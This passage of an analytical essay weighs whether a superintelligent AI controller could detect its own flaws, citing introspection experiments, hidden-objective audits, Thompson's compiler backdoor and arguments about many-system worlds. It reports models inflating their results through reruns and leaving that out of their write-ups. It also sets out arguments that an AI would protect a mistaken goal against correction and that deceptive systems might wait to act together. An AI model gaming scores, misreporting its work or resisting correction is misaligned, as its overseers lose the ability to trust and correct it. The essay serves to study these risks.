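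Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case close to self-inspection. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents that run on Claude. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but deny that such a run shows that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes the specification and the model.

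None of these projects proved anything about the judgment of the AI that wrote the proofs. Someone can write down exactly what a compression library should do, but nobody has a formal specification of good advice, and a language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers.

### A model that was right when the experts were wrong

Better evidence about judgment comes from physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that a computer can check. A world expert would typically need up to a day to solve one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49.

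Astra's score looked lower at first because several of its answers differed from the experts' solutions. On review, the experts found subtle errors in their own work, and in all these cases Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution. An older test had the same problem on a larger scale. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 98 answers that had been marked wrong, out of 202 questions. It attributed 86 of these to errors in the questions or reference answers, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the model.

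A superintelligence would presumably find far more of the mistakes people have left in science and engineering, including mistakes in its own design. But Astra was solving a problem, not checking anyone's work. Its answer disagreed with another answer, and people then worked out which was right. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct and nobody would have had a reason to look again.

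Astra also misjudged some problems. Without web access it failed on three more, and it wrongly dismissed two of those as impossible to solve.

### Can models see what is happening inside them?

One way for a controller to find a hidden habit would be to observe its own workings directly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's models could do this. As a language model reads and writes, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent what it is processing. Lindsey recorded the activation pattern for a word such as "bread", added it to the activations in an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

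At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. A detection counted only if it came before the model mentioned the word, so that the model could not infer the answer from its own output. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. The injections also didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward saying yes doesn't explain the detections.

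The model depended heavily on being told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 answers in 50 suggested it had recognised the injected concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the test on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download.

| Version of Gemma | Noticed an injection | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
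|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| With its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The researchers suspected that training had taught Gemma to deny having thoughts, and that this hid some of what it could detect. Before that training, however, Gemma reported an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one, so its reports were useless for detecting injections.

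When flaws are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose one internal state in 1,000 is faulty and the second version of Gemma inspects a million states. It would notice about 640 of the 1,000 faulty states and raise about 73,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Opus 4.1 might do no better, because even with no false alarms in 100 trials, its false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3 percent.

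A system can also detect that something is wrong without correctly identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found no false alarms in 80 control trials with two other models, but the models often noticed that something was there and then named the wrong concept, commonly apples.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that these tests measure introspection. They added a condition in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Models that had seemed good at detecting injections often reported one here too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was an available answer, the models could not reliably tell the two cases apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. They don't claim that models lack introspection,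 and they think training could probably teach a model to distinguish the two cases.

If they are right, the method has a serious gap as a way for a system to find its own flaws. A detector of unusual activity could respond to an injected thought because the thought departs from the model's normal state. But a flaw that has been there since training is part of that normal state, so there is no reason to expect the detector to respond to it.

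Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a self-check can go wrong. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's previous answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called it an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that answer, the model accepted the word as its own. It was apparently checking the word against its earlier intentions, as recorded in the activations Lindsey had altered.

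### Correcting mistakes and admitting them

Models seem to find it harder to notice a mistake when it is their own. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 models, he measured an average "blind spot", the shortfall in correcting their own errors, of 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 percent. The models evidently could correct themselves but often didn't, which is encouraging for a system that could redesign its own behavior.

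Hidden objectives are harder to audit. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic secretly trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in training would rate highly, including things users would not want. Four teams of researchers then investigated it without knowing what was wrong. Three found the objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. Anthropic later gave the task to an AI agent, which succeeded in 13 percent of attempts, or 42 percent when another agent pooled the findings of many investigations. The original exercise could not measure false alarms because the only model investigated was flawed.

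A model can also know about a problem and leave it out of its report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that the research group Epoch AI ran in October 2026. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for speed, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

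Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky results. The best of ten scores from a useless method will, on average, be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. According to the transcripts, both models knew that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating the training "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's omitted them.

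A superintelligent controller as a whole might want accurate information about its flaws, but it would probably rely on many agents to test its parts. If those agents had learned in training to make their results look good, their reports would overstate the controller's soundness. This possibility weakens the assumption that a superintelligence would have reason to expose its flaws.

### Checks by the same model, a copy and a different model

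A model reviewing its work within one conversation has all its earlier reasoning in its context, including the mistakes. In one run of TheoPhysEval, GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest.

A fresh copy doesn't inherit the conversation, so it can catch slips that happen by chance. Chandra and colleagues ran each model once with web access and once without, which gives a rough idea of what a second run can do. With the web, Claude Opus 5.5 took the starting data for one problem from a published paper instead of from the question. It didn't repeat that slip in the other run, so a second copy would have exposed it. But in both runs it drew the same wrong conclusion about how fast an infinite series converges, so a second copy would have confirmed that mistake.

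A different model, Astra, solved those problems, so its answers would have exposed both. But all five models failed one problem. With web access, that was Astra's only failure, so the other models' answers could not have corrected it. A controller far more capable than every other system would be in a similar position, because outside checkers would be too weak to help on the hardest questions. Weaker checkers might still be useful where checking an answer is easier than finding it.

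A proof checker can verify a proof regardless of how the prover found it, and it doesn't use the prover's methods of reasoning. For properties that people can state precisely, a simple checker gives better protection than a second review by the same model.

### What carries over to far more capable systems

The evidence strongly suggests that a superintelligence could find its own coding errors and breaches of a stated specification. Today's models already find bugs that years of testing missed, and a better prover can tackle larger programs without making the program that checks its proofs any less reliable. A superintelligence would probably leave few ordinary bugs in software it cared about. Its forecasts of common events should also become well calibrated, since it would have plenty of outcomes to learn from.

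The low introspection scores are a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do. The models in those experiments are much weaker than the best current ones, and small changes improved their scores substantially. Training a single added set of numbers raised Gemma's detection rate by 75 percentage points on concepts it had not practised with, without adding false alarms.

However, self-knowledge does not necessarily grow with intelligence. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models that Lindsey tested, did best, but among the others he found no strong link between general capability and success. The later stages of training mattered a great deal. A more capable system is also likely to be larger and more complicated, so its skill at inspecting itself has to grow faster than its complexity.

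The experiments on introspection and hidden objectives also share a limitation that greater capability does not remove. Researchers planted the thought or objective themselves, because they needed to know the right answer to score the result. A model's success rate on planted flaws may be very different from its success rate on flaws that arose by accident in training, which nobody has listed.

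## Which flaws would survive its own checks?

Some flaws might survive no matter how skilled a superintelligence became at inspecting itself, because its checks would contain the same mistake or because no check could settle the matter. Writers on AI and computing have proposed several such limits, which vary greatly in strength. The most famous, Gödel's theorem, is among the weakest as an objection to a single controller.

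### A mistaken goal passes its own test

Suppose a controller's founders tell it to maximize the average human lifespan. They also want people to enjoy their long lives, but enjoyment is hard to measure, so they leave it out of the goal. The controller keeps everyone in safe, dull rooms, and people live to 110 on average. The system passes every check that compares its results with the goal.

A superintelligence would probably notice the problem. It could read what the founders wrote, listen to people's complaints and work out exactly what the founders had meant. But it might still have no reason to change its goal. If it expects people to live to 110 under its present goal and to 95 under the one the founders intended, the correction would count, by its present goal, as a loss of 15 years of life per person.

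Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a conference paper published the following year, argued that this would apply to almost any advanced AI unless its designers prevented it. He assumed that such systems would come to represent their goals as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how desirable it is. An agent with utility function U that considers replacing it with another function, V, compares

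expected U if it keeps U, with expected U if it adopts V.

An agent that pursues U will usually achieve more of it than one that pursues something else, so it keeps U.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books and somehow acquires the goal of burning them. An intelligent agent would study itself closely before changing its own code, because such a change would ruin its whole future by its current standards. That care would help it catch coding errors and accidental changes of goal, but it would also protect a goal that had been wrong from the start.

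Omohundro allowed three exceptions to his claim that agents will try to preserve their utility functions. An agent's goal might refer to its own utility function, for example by rewarding the agent for setting the stored function to zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of the function that it never expected to use. An agent might also adopt a desire for revenge and let its rivals know, to deter them from attacking. None of these would lead an agent to correct a mistaken goal.

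The argument is weaker for an AI that has no definite goal, only a loose collection of habits learned in training, some of which might favor listening to objections. Omohundro expected self-improvement to remove conflicts between preferences because they waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. But a system can resolve such conflicts in more than one way, and the habit of listening might survive.

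Designers could also try to make the controller corrigible. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses this term for an agent that cooperates with correction, including shutdown and changes to its goals, despite incentives to resist. Nobody yet knows whether a system capable enough to resist can be made corrigible.

A wrong goal will almost certainly pass any test that uses that goal as its standard. Whether the controller would also resist correction depends on how people build it.

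### Thompson's compiler

A check can also fail because the tester and the thing tested share an assumption, as when programming teams work from the same wrong specification. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) shows how completely this can hide a flaw, using the example of compilers, the programs that translate source code people can read into executable code a computer can run.

The compiler for the C programming language is written in C, so each version translates the source code of the next. Suppose programmers want the compiler to recognize "\v" as the symbol for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They can't use "\v" in the compiler's own source code at first, because the existing compiler doesn't recognize it. They first write that "\v" means 11, and compile that. The new compiler recognizes the symbol, so they can change the source to say that "\v" means "\v".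 The number 11 no longer appears in the source code, but each compiler passes it on to the next.

If someone had typed 12 by mistake in the first step, every later compiler could have inherited the error, and nobody would have found it by reading the current source code.

Thompson used the same mechanism to hide a backdoor on purpose. He altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code to accept a password he knew. He then made a second alteration so that, whenever the compiler compiled its own source code, it added both alterations to the new compiler. After compiling this version once, he could delete both from the source code. From then on, a programmer could read every line of source code for the compiler and the login program, recompile both, and still have a login program that let Thompson in. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*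 (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

The remedy, diverse double-compiling, requires a second compiler of separate origin. Wheeler (2009) proved in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that it works under stated assumptions.

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler whose executable code looks different from the suspect's, because another program translated it, but which should behave as the source code specifies.
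2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again. If the suspect is honest, the new compiler behaves exactly as it does, so the output should be identical to the suspect itself.
3. Compare the two files bit by bit. If they differ, either the suspect does not match its source code or one of the method's assumptions is false.

Wheeler tried the method on a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. The compiler had passed the usual test of reproducing itself from clean source code, but the comparison exposed the added code, which targeted a login program. He also applied the method successfully to GCC, a widely used compiler, with an Intel compiler as the second.

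The method also exposed an accidental bug. A small compiler called tcc mishandled certain 8-bit numbers, so it wrote some instructions in a longer form than necessary when it compiled itself. It reproduced itself exactly, including the bug, so the difference appeared only when Wheeler used GCC, which handled those numbers correctly. tcc's developers had already listed the bug, but Wheeler learned this only after tracking it down.

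The second compiler can be slow and lack most features, since it has to compile only one program correctly. Similarly, a controller's outside checker might not need to be nearly as capable as the controller. But the method works because the rules of C settle what the source code should do, so two compilers should agree on it, whereas people have no comparable definition of good judgment. The method also shows only that a program matches its source code, so it doesn't catch mistakes in the source code itself.

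Wheeler thought the shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment did not undermine his method, because two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same elaborate, self-copying attack by accident. He accepted that the method would miss an ordinary defect that made both compilers mistranslate the source code in the same way. An accidental flaw in a controller's judgment would be more like such a defect, so there is less reason to expect a second system to expose it.

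In a security mailing list discussion named after Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Gadi Evron (2009) pointed out that the problem does not end with compilers. However far people extend their checks, at some point they take something on faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can include other components. If testers include the operating system, for example, the comparison covers that too. This reduces what they must take on faith but never eliminates it. A second system can be useful even if it is not beyond suspicion, because a flaw escapes detection only if it affects both systems in the same way.

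The outside checks that people provide through courts, auditors and elections may not be independent of one another. Rost examined six requirements that a superintelligent authority should meet, including accountability and people's power to correct it. He argues that requirements that act as separate checks on today's institutions would start to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the authority. If nobody can follow the reasons for a decision, neither an auditor nor a judge can check it. This argument comes from political theory, not measurement, but it describes a common-cause failure of the checks.

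### How many trials does a low failure rate need?

Testing runs into an arithmetical limit. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, it will pass n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers can claim 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p if a system with that failure rate would pass all the trials only 1 percent of the time. They therefore need

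(1 − p)^n = 0.01, or n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Time at one trial an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 6 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 5 years |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 525 years |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years |

The first two are feasible. Littlewood and colleagues report that engineers completed such a test on the software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The original requirement was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, though the regulator accepted one in 1,000. The last row is the target for critical airliner systems.

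A superintelligence could run 4.6 billion one-hour trials in about six months by using a million copies in parallel. But the trials count only if each kind of situation comes up as often as it would in real use. If the system fails and someone corrects the fault, the cautious course is to restart the count from zero, because the correction may have introduced a new fault.

A system can contain many faults that each rarely cause a failure. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults discovered had each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. If 5,000 customers run the same system, such a fault will cause a failure for one of them about once a year. A single system controlling the world might run for thousands of years before the same fault caused a failure, but that failure would affect everyone.

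Some changes can't be tried at full scale before they are made. Suppose the controller decides to replace every crop on Earth with a new kind of food. It can test the food and try the change in one region, but it can't observe a world without the old crops until they are gone. With no full-scale trials (n = 0), the chance of passing is 1 whatever the failure rate, so the absence of earlier failures is no evidence that the change is safe. The controller could simulate the change thousands of times, but a simulation leaves out whatever its designer did not think of.

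This limit is exact for testing alone, and greater intelligence does not change the formula. How much it matters in practice depends on what other evidence there is. A proof can cover more inputs than anyone could test, and someone who understands why a bridge stands does not need to drive 46,000 lorries over it. The controller would be in most danger where it had neither a proof nor a good understanding, which is likely in new situations that involve the whole world.

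### What Gödel, Löb and Rice ruled out

Mathematical logic also limits what a system can prove about itself, but the theorems are much weaker than the claim that no system can know itself.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of deduction that a computer could apply. If such a system is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and consistent, meaning it never leads to a contradiction, then it can't prove some truths of arithmetic, and it can't prove its own consistency.

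Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is less of a limitation than it seems, because a system's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to trust the system. An inconsistent system can prove any statement, including that it is consistent.

Löb's theorem is more of a problem for an AI. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states that any system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" for some statement X can also prove X. The system can therefore prove that its own proofs of X are reliable only when it can already prove X.

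Gödel's second theorem follows from applying Löb's theorem to the statement "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, saying that the system is consistent amounts to saying "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1 is true". If the system could prove that, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

Suppose an AI acts only on what it can prove, and is deciding whether to hand over to a faster version that uses the same axioms. It tries to prove that everything its successor proves will be true. It can't check the successor's proofs one by one, because the successor hasn't produced them yet, and Löb's theorem rules out a general proof. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that the AI can't even affirm that the reasoning it already uses is sound.

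An AI can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. In a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff gave two constructions of an endless line of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. The obstacle is therefore not absolute, although these mathematical constructions are far from a working machine.

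The same difficulty affects formal models of belief. Game theorists and computer scientists use logics of knowledge and belief to model agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of this kind become inconsistent when the agents can reason about self-referential sentences, and it offers two alternatives that avoid the problem.

Another response is to use probabilities instead of seeking certainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The prices must prevent any trader who uses an efficiently computable strategy and risks only a limited amount of money from making unlimited profits.

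Such a system can hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without contradiction. One example is the statement "the price of this share is below 50 cents". If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the statement would be true and traders would profit by buying, and if it were clearly above, they would profit by selling. The price therefore settles so close to 50 cents that nobody can exploit the difference.

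The system also comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as not expecting its later beliefs to be wrong in any particular direction. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it uses computing power inefficiently and most of its good properties appear only in the long run, with poor guarantees about how long that is. Still, it shows that a system can have well-founded confidence in its own reasoning without a proof.

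Rice's theorem, from 1953, applies to any property of program behavior that some programs have and others lack, such as printing 1 when given 0. No single method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to an AI that changes itself. They consider a gate, a procedure that examines each proposed update and always reaches a decision. They prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any gate, someone could write an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The result also holds for a gate that makes random choices, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

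Despite these results, a gate can avoid accepting any bad update if it accepts only those that come with a proof of improvement, though it will miss some good ones. Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, such as those Claude wrote for 123 software libraries. Moser and colleagues also show that the guarantees hold again if each test has a fixed length and the number of proposals is finite, because the gate can then run every test to the end.

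However, those guarantees cover only the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the test score and lower true performance. Suppose a controller tests farming methods for one year. Each update raises that year's harvest by 1 percent but depletes the soil enough to lower the harvest ten years later by 2 percent. After 20 updates, the test year's harvest is up by 22 percent and the later harvest is down by a third. This danger seems more realistic than an update designed to contradict the gate, because a controller that must make decisions on time has to use tests that end.

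The theorems also apply to outside checkers. A rival AI can't decide every question about every program or prove its own consistency. The theorems therefore give little reason to prefer many systems to one. The failures in the engineering record don't come from these limits either. Ariane 5 was lost because its engineers had left the trajectory out of a specification, and nothing in Gödel's theorem prevented them from including it.

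### Perfect copies of a founding mistake

Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors see things differently, but an AI need not change this way. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of goals for an extremely long time by storing it digitally and correcting errors in the copies.

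The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a controller keeps nine copies of its goals in different places. Each stored bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in a year, and once a year the controller compares the copies and restores each bit to the majority value. It loses a bit only if at least five of the nine copies flip in the same year. There are 126 ways to choose five copies from nine, so the chance is about

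126 × (10^−6)^5 ≈ 1.3 × 10^−28.

If the goals take up ten trillion bits, roughly the size of a large AI model today, the chance of losing even one bit in a million years is about one in a billion.

This calculation assumes that failures are independent, as the early argument for N-version programming did. The assumption is much more reasonable here, because a stray particle that flips a bit in a copy on one continent doesn't affect a copy on another. A bug in the program that compares the copies would be a shared cause of failure, but a superintelligence could probably prove such a simple program correct.

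Error correction can restore only what the founders originally stored. If they made a mistake, all nine copies contain it, so a vote among the copies won't detect it. The controller treats any later change to the mistake, even one that happens to fix it, as damage and reverses it. More accurate copying therefore makes the mistake less likely to disappear by accident.

The United States Constitution of 1787 protected slavery. Later generations were able to abolish it by amendment in 1865 because the founders had included a procedure for amendments. An AI's founders could likewise give it a way to correct its goals, and error correction would preserve that ability too. The controller could aim to do what people really want while remaining uncertain about what that is, rather than pursue a fixed goal. By Omohundro's argument, it would then protect its own willingness to learn, which would work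 in people's favor.

A calculation shows why such a controller would keep looking for mistakes. Suppose it is 95 percent sure that people want policy A and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that A would be a disaster. Adopting A is worth 100 if it is right and −1,000 if it is wrong, so its expected value is 45. Asking people first reveals the right policy, worth 100, but subtracts 1 for the effort, leaving 99, so the controller asks. If it were completely certain of A, adopting it at once would seem to be worth 100, and it would never ask.

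This is the best answer to founding mistakes, but it works only for mistakes the controller considers possible. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner who follows Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, can never move away from a probability of 0 or 1. If the founders ruled out a possibility completely, or never thought of it, no evidence will convince the controller of it. The method of learning can also be wrong. A controller that learned what people want only from those who could write would keep misjudging everyone else, however uncertain it was about its conclusions.

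The controller's uncertainty also shrinks as evidence accumulates. In the example, asking stops being worthwhile once the controller is more than about 99.9 percent sure of A. After several centuries it might be that sure because everyone it asked had agreed. But those people would have attended schools it ran and read news it selected, so they might share its mistake. Wheeler advised that the suspect compiler should ideally never have compiled the second one. By the same reasoning, people whose education the controller had not shaped would be best placed to find a founding mistake.

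## Would a world of many systems contain the failure?

A founding mistake that everyone under one controller has learned to accept might be obvious to people who grew up under another. A world of many systems would probably have such outsiders. To contain the failure, they would also need a way to limit the damage, and the damage might reach them before they could act.

### How neighbours limit the damage

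According to Bostrom, when one state among many stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, more successful states may overtake it, invade it or intervene in its affairs. Some of its people may emigrate. Inventions made elsewhere eventually reach it, and the example of more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of this would happen under a bad singleton, because there would be no other states.

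Suppose that each region of the world has its own AI controller, and one of them has a serious flaw. A country may need decades to imitate its neighbour's institutions, but this region could replace its controller with a copy of a neighbour's better one in days, provided that people could still switch the old one off. But the region would also acquire any flaws its neighbour had not yet discovered. If nine of ten regions did this in turn, all ten might end up running the same design.

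Emigration would probably work less well, because people would travel no faster than they do now, while a controller could fail within hours or close the border. It might still be a useful warning to the neighbours.

Competition is better at removing incompetent controllers than dangerous ones. A controller that wastes its harvests will fall behind, but one that neglects its people to build factories and weapons may get ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that systems that do not prioritize accumulating power are likely to lose influence to those that do.

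Intervention is the only item on Bostrom's list that could forcibly stop a dangerous controller. For it to work, the other regions would have to agree to act and be strong enough to win, and the faulty controller would have to lack any weapon that could destroy them in return.

### Must every system fail, or only one?

A ruinous economic system mostly harms the state that adopts it, and the damage takes years. Other failures could spread to everyone. Whether a world of many systems is safer depends largely on whether a catastrophe requires all of them to fail or only one.

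Suppose ten regions each have their own controller, and each controller has an independent 2 percent chance of a fatal flaw. If the damage stays local, the chance of losing all ten regions is 0.02^10, which is practically zero. If any one failure destroys everyone, the world survives only if all ten controllers are sound, so the chance of total loss is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. A single controller of the same quality would carry a 2 percent risk.

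| Arrangement | Chance of losing at least one region | Chance of losing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| One controller for all ten regions | 2% | 2% |
| Ten controllers, unrelated flaws, damage stays local | 18% | 1 in 100 quadrillion |
| Ten controllers, a tenth of flaws shared by all, damage stays local | 17% | 0.2% |
| Ten controllers, unrelated flaws, any failure destroys everyone | 18% | 18% |

If the systems share even a tenth of their flaws, the chance of losing everything rises from almost zero to 1 in 500, which is still only a tenth of the chance with one controller. However, the chance of losing at least one region is eight or nine times as high with many systems as with one.

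Real failures would fall between these extremes. Let q be the chance that a controller has a fatal flaw, N the number of controllers, c the share of flaws common to all of them, and r the chance that a failure in one region goes on to destroy the rest. When q is small,

P(total loss) ≈ q[c + N(1 − c)r].

A single controller has a risk of q, so the plural world is safer if the expression in brackets is less than 1. Unless the controllers share every flaw, this holds whenever r is less than 1/N. With ten controllers, the plural world is safer if fewer than one in ten local failures spreads to everyone, and with a hundred controllers, if fewer than one in a hundred does. Shared flaws reduce the difference in risk between the two worlds but do not change which is safer. More controllers might still be an advantage if each then had too little power to destroy the others.

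The value of r varies greatly from one failure to another. A controller that misjudges its soil ruins its own harvest, but one that lets a dangerous virus escape from a laboratory or starts a nuclear war could harm every region. With ten controllers, such a disaster could begin in ten places. Some of the disagreement about worlds with many systems probably comes from people imagining different disasters.

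For most disasters, r should be small. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that an argument that humanity would go extinct has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, even though people live far apart and in very different circumstances. They distinguish extinction from the collapse of civilization, which some people could survive without being able to rebuild.

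### The case for many systems

Several recent papers argue that relying on one AI is dangerous even if it has good goals. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) calls a single aligned optimiser a single point of failure. If its alignment is subtly wrong, or if the world changes in ways its training did not cover, there is no other system to reveal the mistake or take over.

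Trivedi and colleagues answer the objection that many interacting systems fail in worse ways than one well-aligned system. They accept that decentralization guarantees nothing by itself, but argue that a single system would also have to act among people and institutions that adapt to it. This is a good reply for a powerful AI released into today's world, but it is weaker for a singleton, which could control much of what would otherwise adapt.

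The internet, immune systems and ecological networks are cited as evidence that distributed systems are resilient. In these examples one part can rarely destroy the others, whereas a superintelligent controller might be able to. The human body is perhaps a closer comparison, because a single cancerous cell among its roughly 30 trillion can eventually kill it. People live for decades because the body stops nearly all such cells, which keeps r extraordinarily low.

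Rost also calls a single governing AI a catastrophic single point of failure. He cites James Scott's account of how government attempts to reorganise society cause disasters when officials have great faith in their plan and the power to impose it, and society is too weak to resist. Rost adds that institutions find it hard to detect their own decay. An AI's superior analysis would not solve this if the decay affected the AI's objective.

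Rost thinks better institutional design might fix the single point of failure, for example by having several AI agents check one another. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within it. A singleton could therefore have some of the advantages of a plural world, as long as its highest authority did not override the checks when they were most needed.

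The computer scientist Boaz Barak goes further, arguing in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. In a discussion of that work, he described a world in which some AIs are aligned and a fraction, he hoped a very small one, are not.

Numbers would help the aligned systems. If one of ten equally strong regions turned hostile, the other nine would together have nine times its resources. They could block every attack as long as blocking an attack took no more than nine times the resources of launching it. Nobody knows what that ratio would be for weapons that a superintelligence might invent.

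### Would the systems be different enough?

This defence requires the other nine controllers to be sound. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that aligned and misaligned systems are unlikely to exist at the same time, because advanced AIs will probably all be aligned to about the same degree.

His argument is mostly economic. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so its owner will run many copies instead of training a new system for each job. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license the system than to train a competitor. A government that insists on having its own will probably copy the method that worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will use the first systems to help build later ones, which will tend to have similar alignment. Less careful developers may eventually be able to afford an equivalent of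 the first system, but by then the leading systems will be far ahead of it.

If Hubinger is right, people can't count on good AIs to defeat bad ones. He also thought there might be no early warning of deception. A lone deceptive system might act too soon to avoid being replaced. If its likely replacements had similar goals, it would have less reason to hurry, and all the deceptive systems could wait until they were likely to succeed together.

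A commenter replied that systems built with the same algorithms could still differ in alignment, because developers would fine-tune them (train them further) for different tasks. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning a general enough system mostly changes which task it does and leaves its underlying goals unchanged. The commenter also expected some deceptive systems to be incompetent enough to get caught, which would give a warning no matter how similar the systems were.

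The market is about as concentrated as Hubinger's economic argument suggests. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88 percent of the language models that businesses accessed through programming interfaces in late 2025. They contrast this with civilization, which has been resilient because its many peoples and institutions fail for unrelated reasons. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on AI and cryptography, notes that AI agents seem to have less natural diversity than people, so designers may need to build it in. Today's models do share more mistakes than chance would predict, but not all of them, and wrong answers on a test are only indirect evidence about goals.

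In the ten-region example, Hubinger's view means that c is close to 1. The chance of total loss would then be close to 2 percent, about the same as with a single controller. His argument therefore shows that a world of many systems might provide little protection from bad goals, but not that it would be more dangerous.

Controllers with the same accidental flaw might also fail at different times. Suppose that local weather activates the flaw about once a century in each of ten regions, and that the regions' weather is unrelated. After the first region failed, another would fail about 11 years later on average, which might be long enough to find and correct the flaw. A worldwide trigger would leave no such gap, and neither would deceptive systems that were waiting for the same opportunity.

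Regions might make their AI systems more diverse by using different alignment methods. Every known method can fail, so researchers increasingly recommend using several at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this protects people only to the extent that the methods fail under different conditions. They recommend prioritizing research on methods whose failures are unlikely to coincide with those of the leading ones.

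Dividing the methods among regions would not necessarily help. Suppose there are three methods, each with an independent 10 percent chance of failing everywhere it is used, and a controller is safe if at least one of its methods works. If every region uses all three, the chance of losing every region is 0.1 percent. It is the same if each region uses only one and all three are in use somewhere, because all three must still fail. But the chance of losing at least some regions rises from 0.1 percent to 27 percent. It is therefore better to combine methods within each system where possible, and to vary between regions only what a single system can't combine, such as training on different data.

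### When one failure causes the next

Tightly coupled systems could fail together even if their flaws were completely different. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how this might happen.

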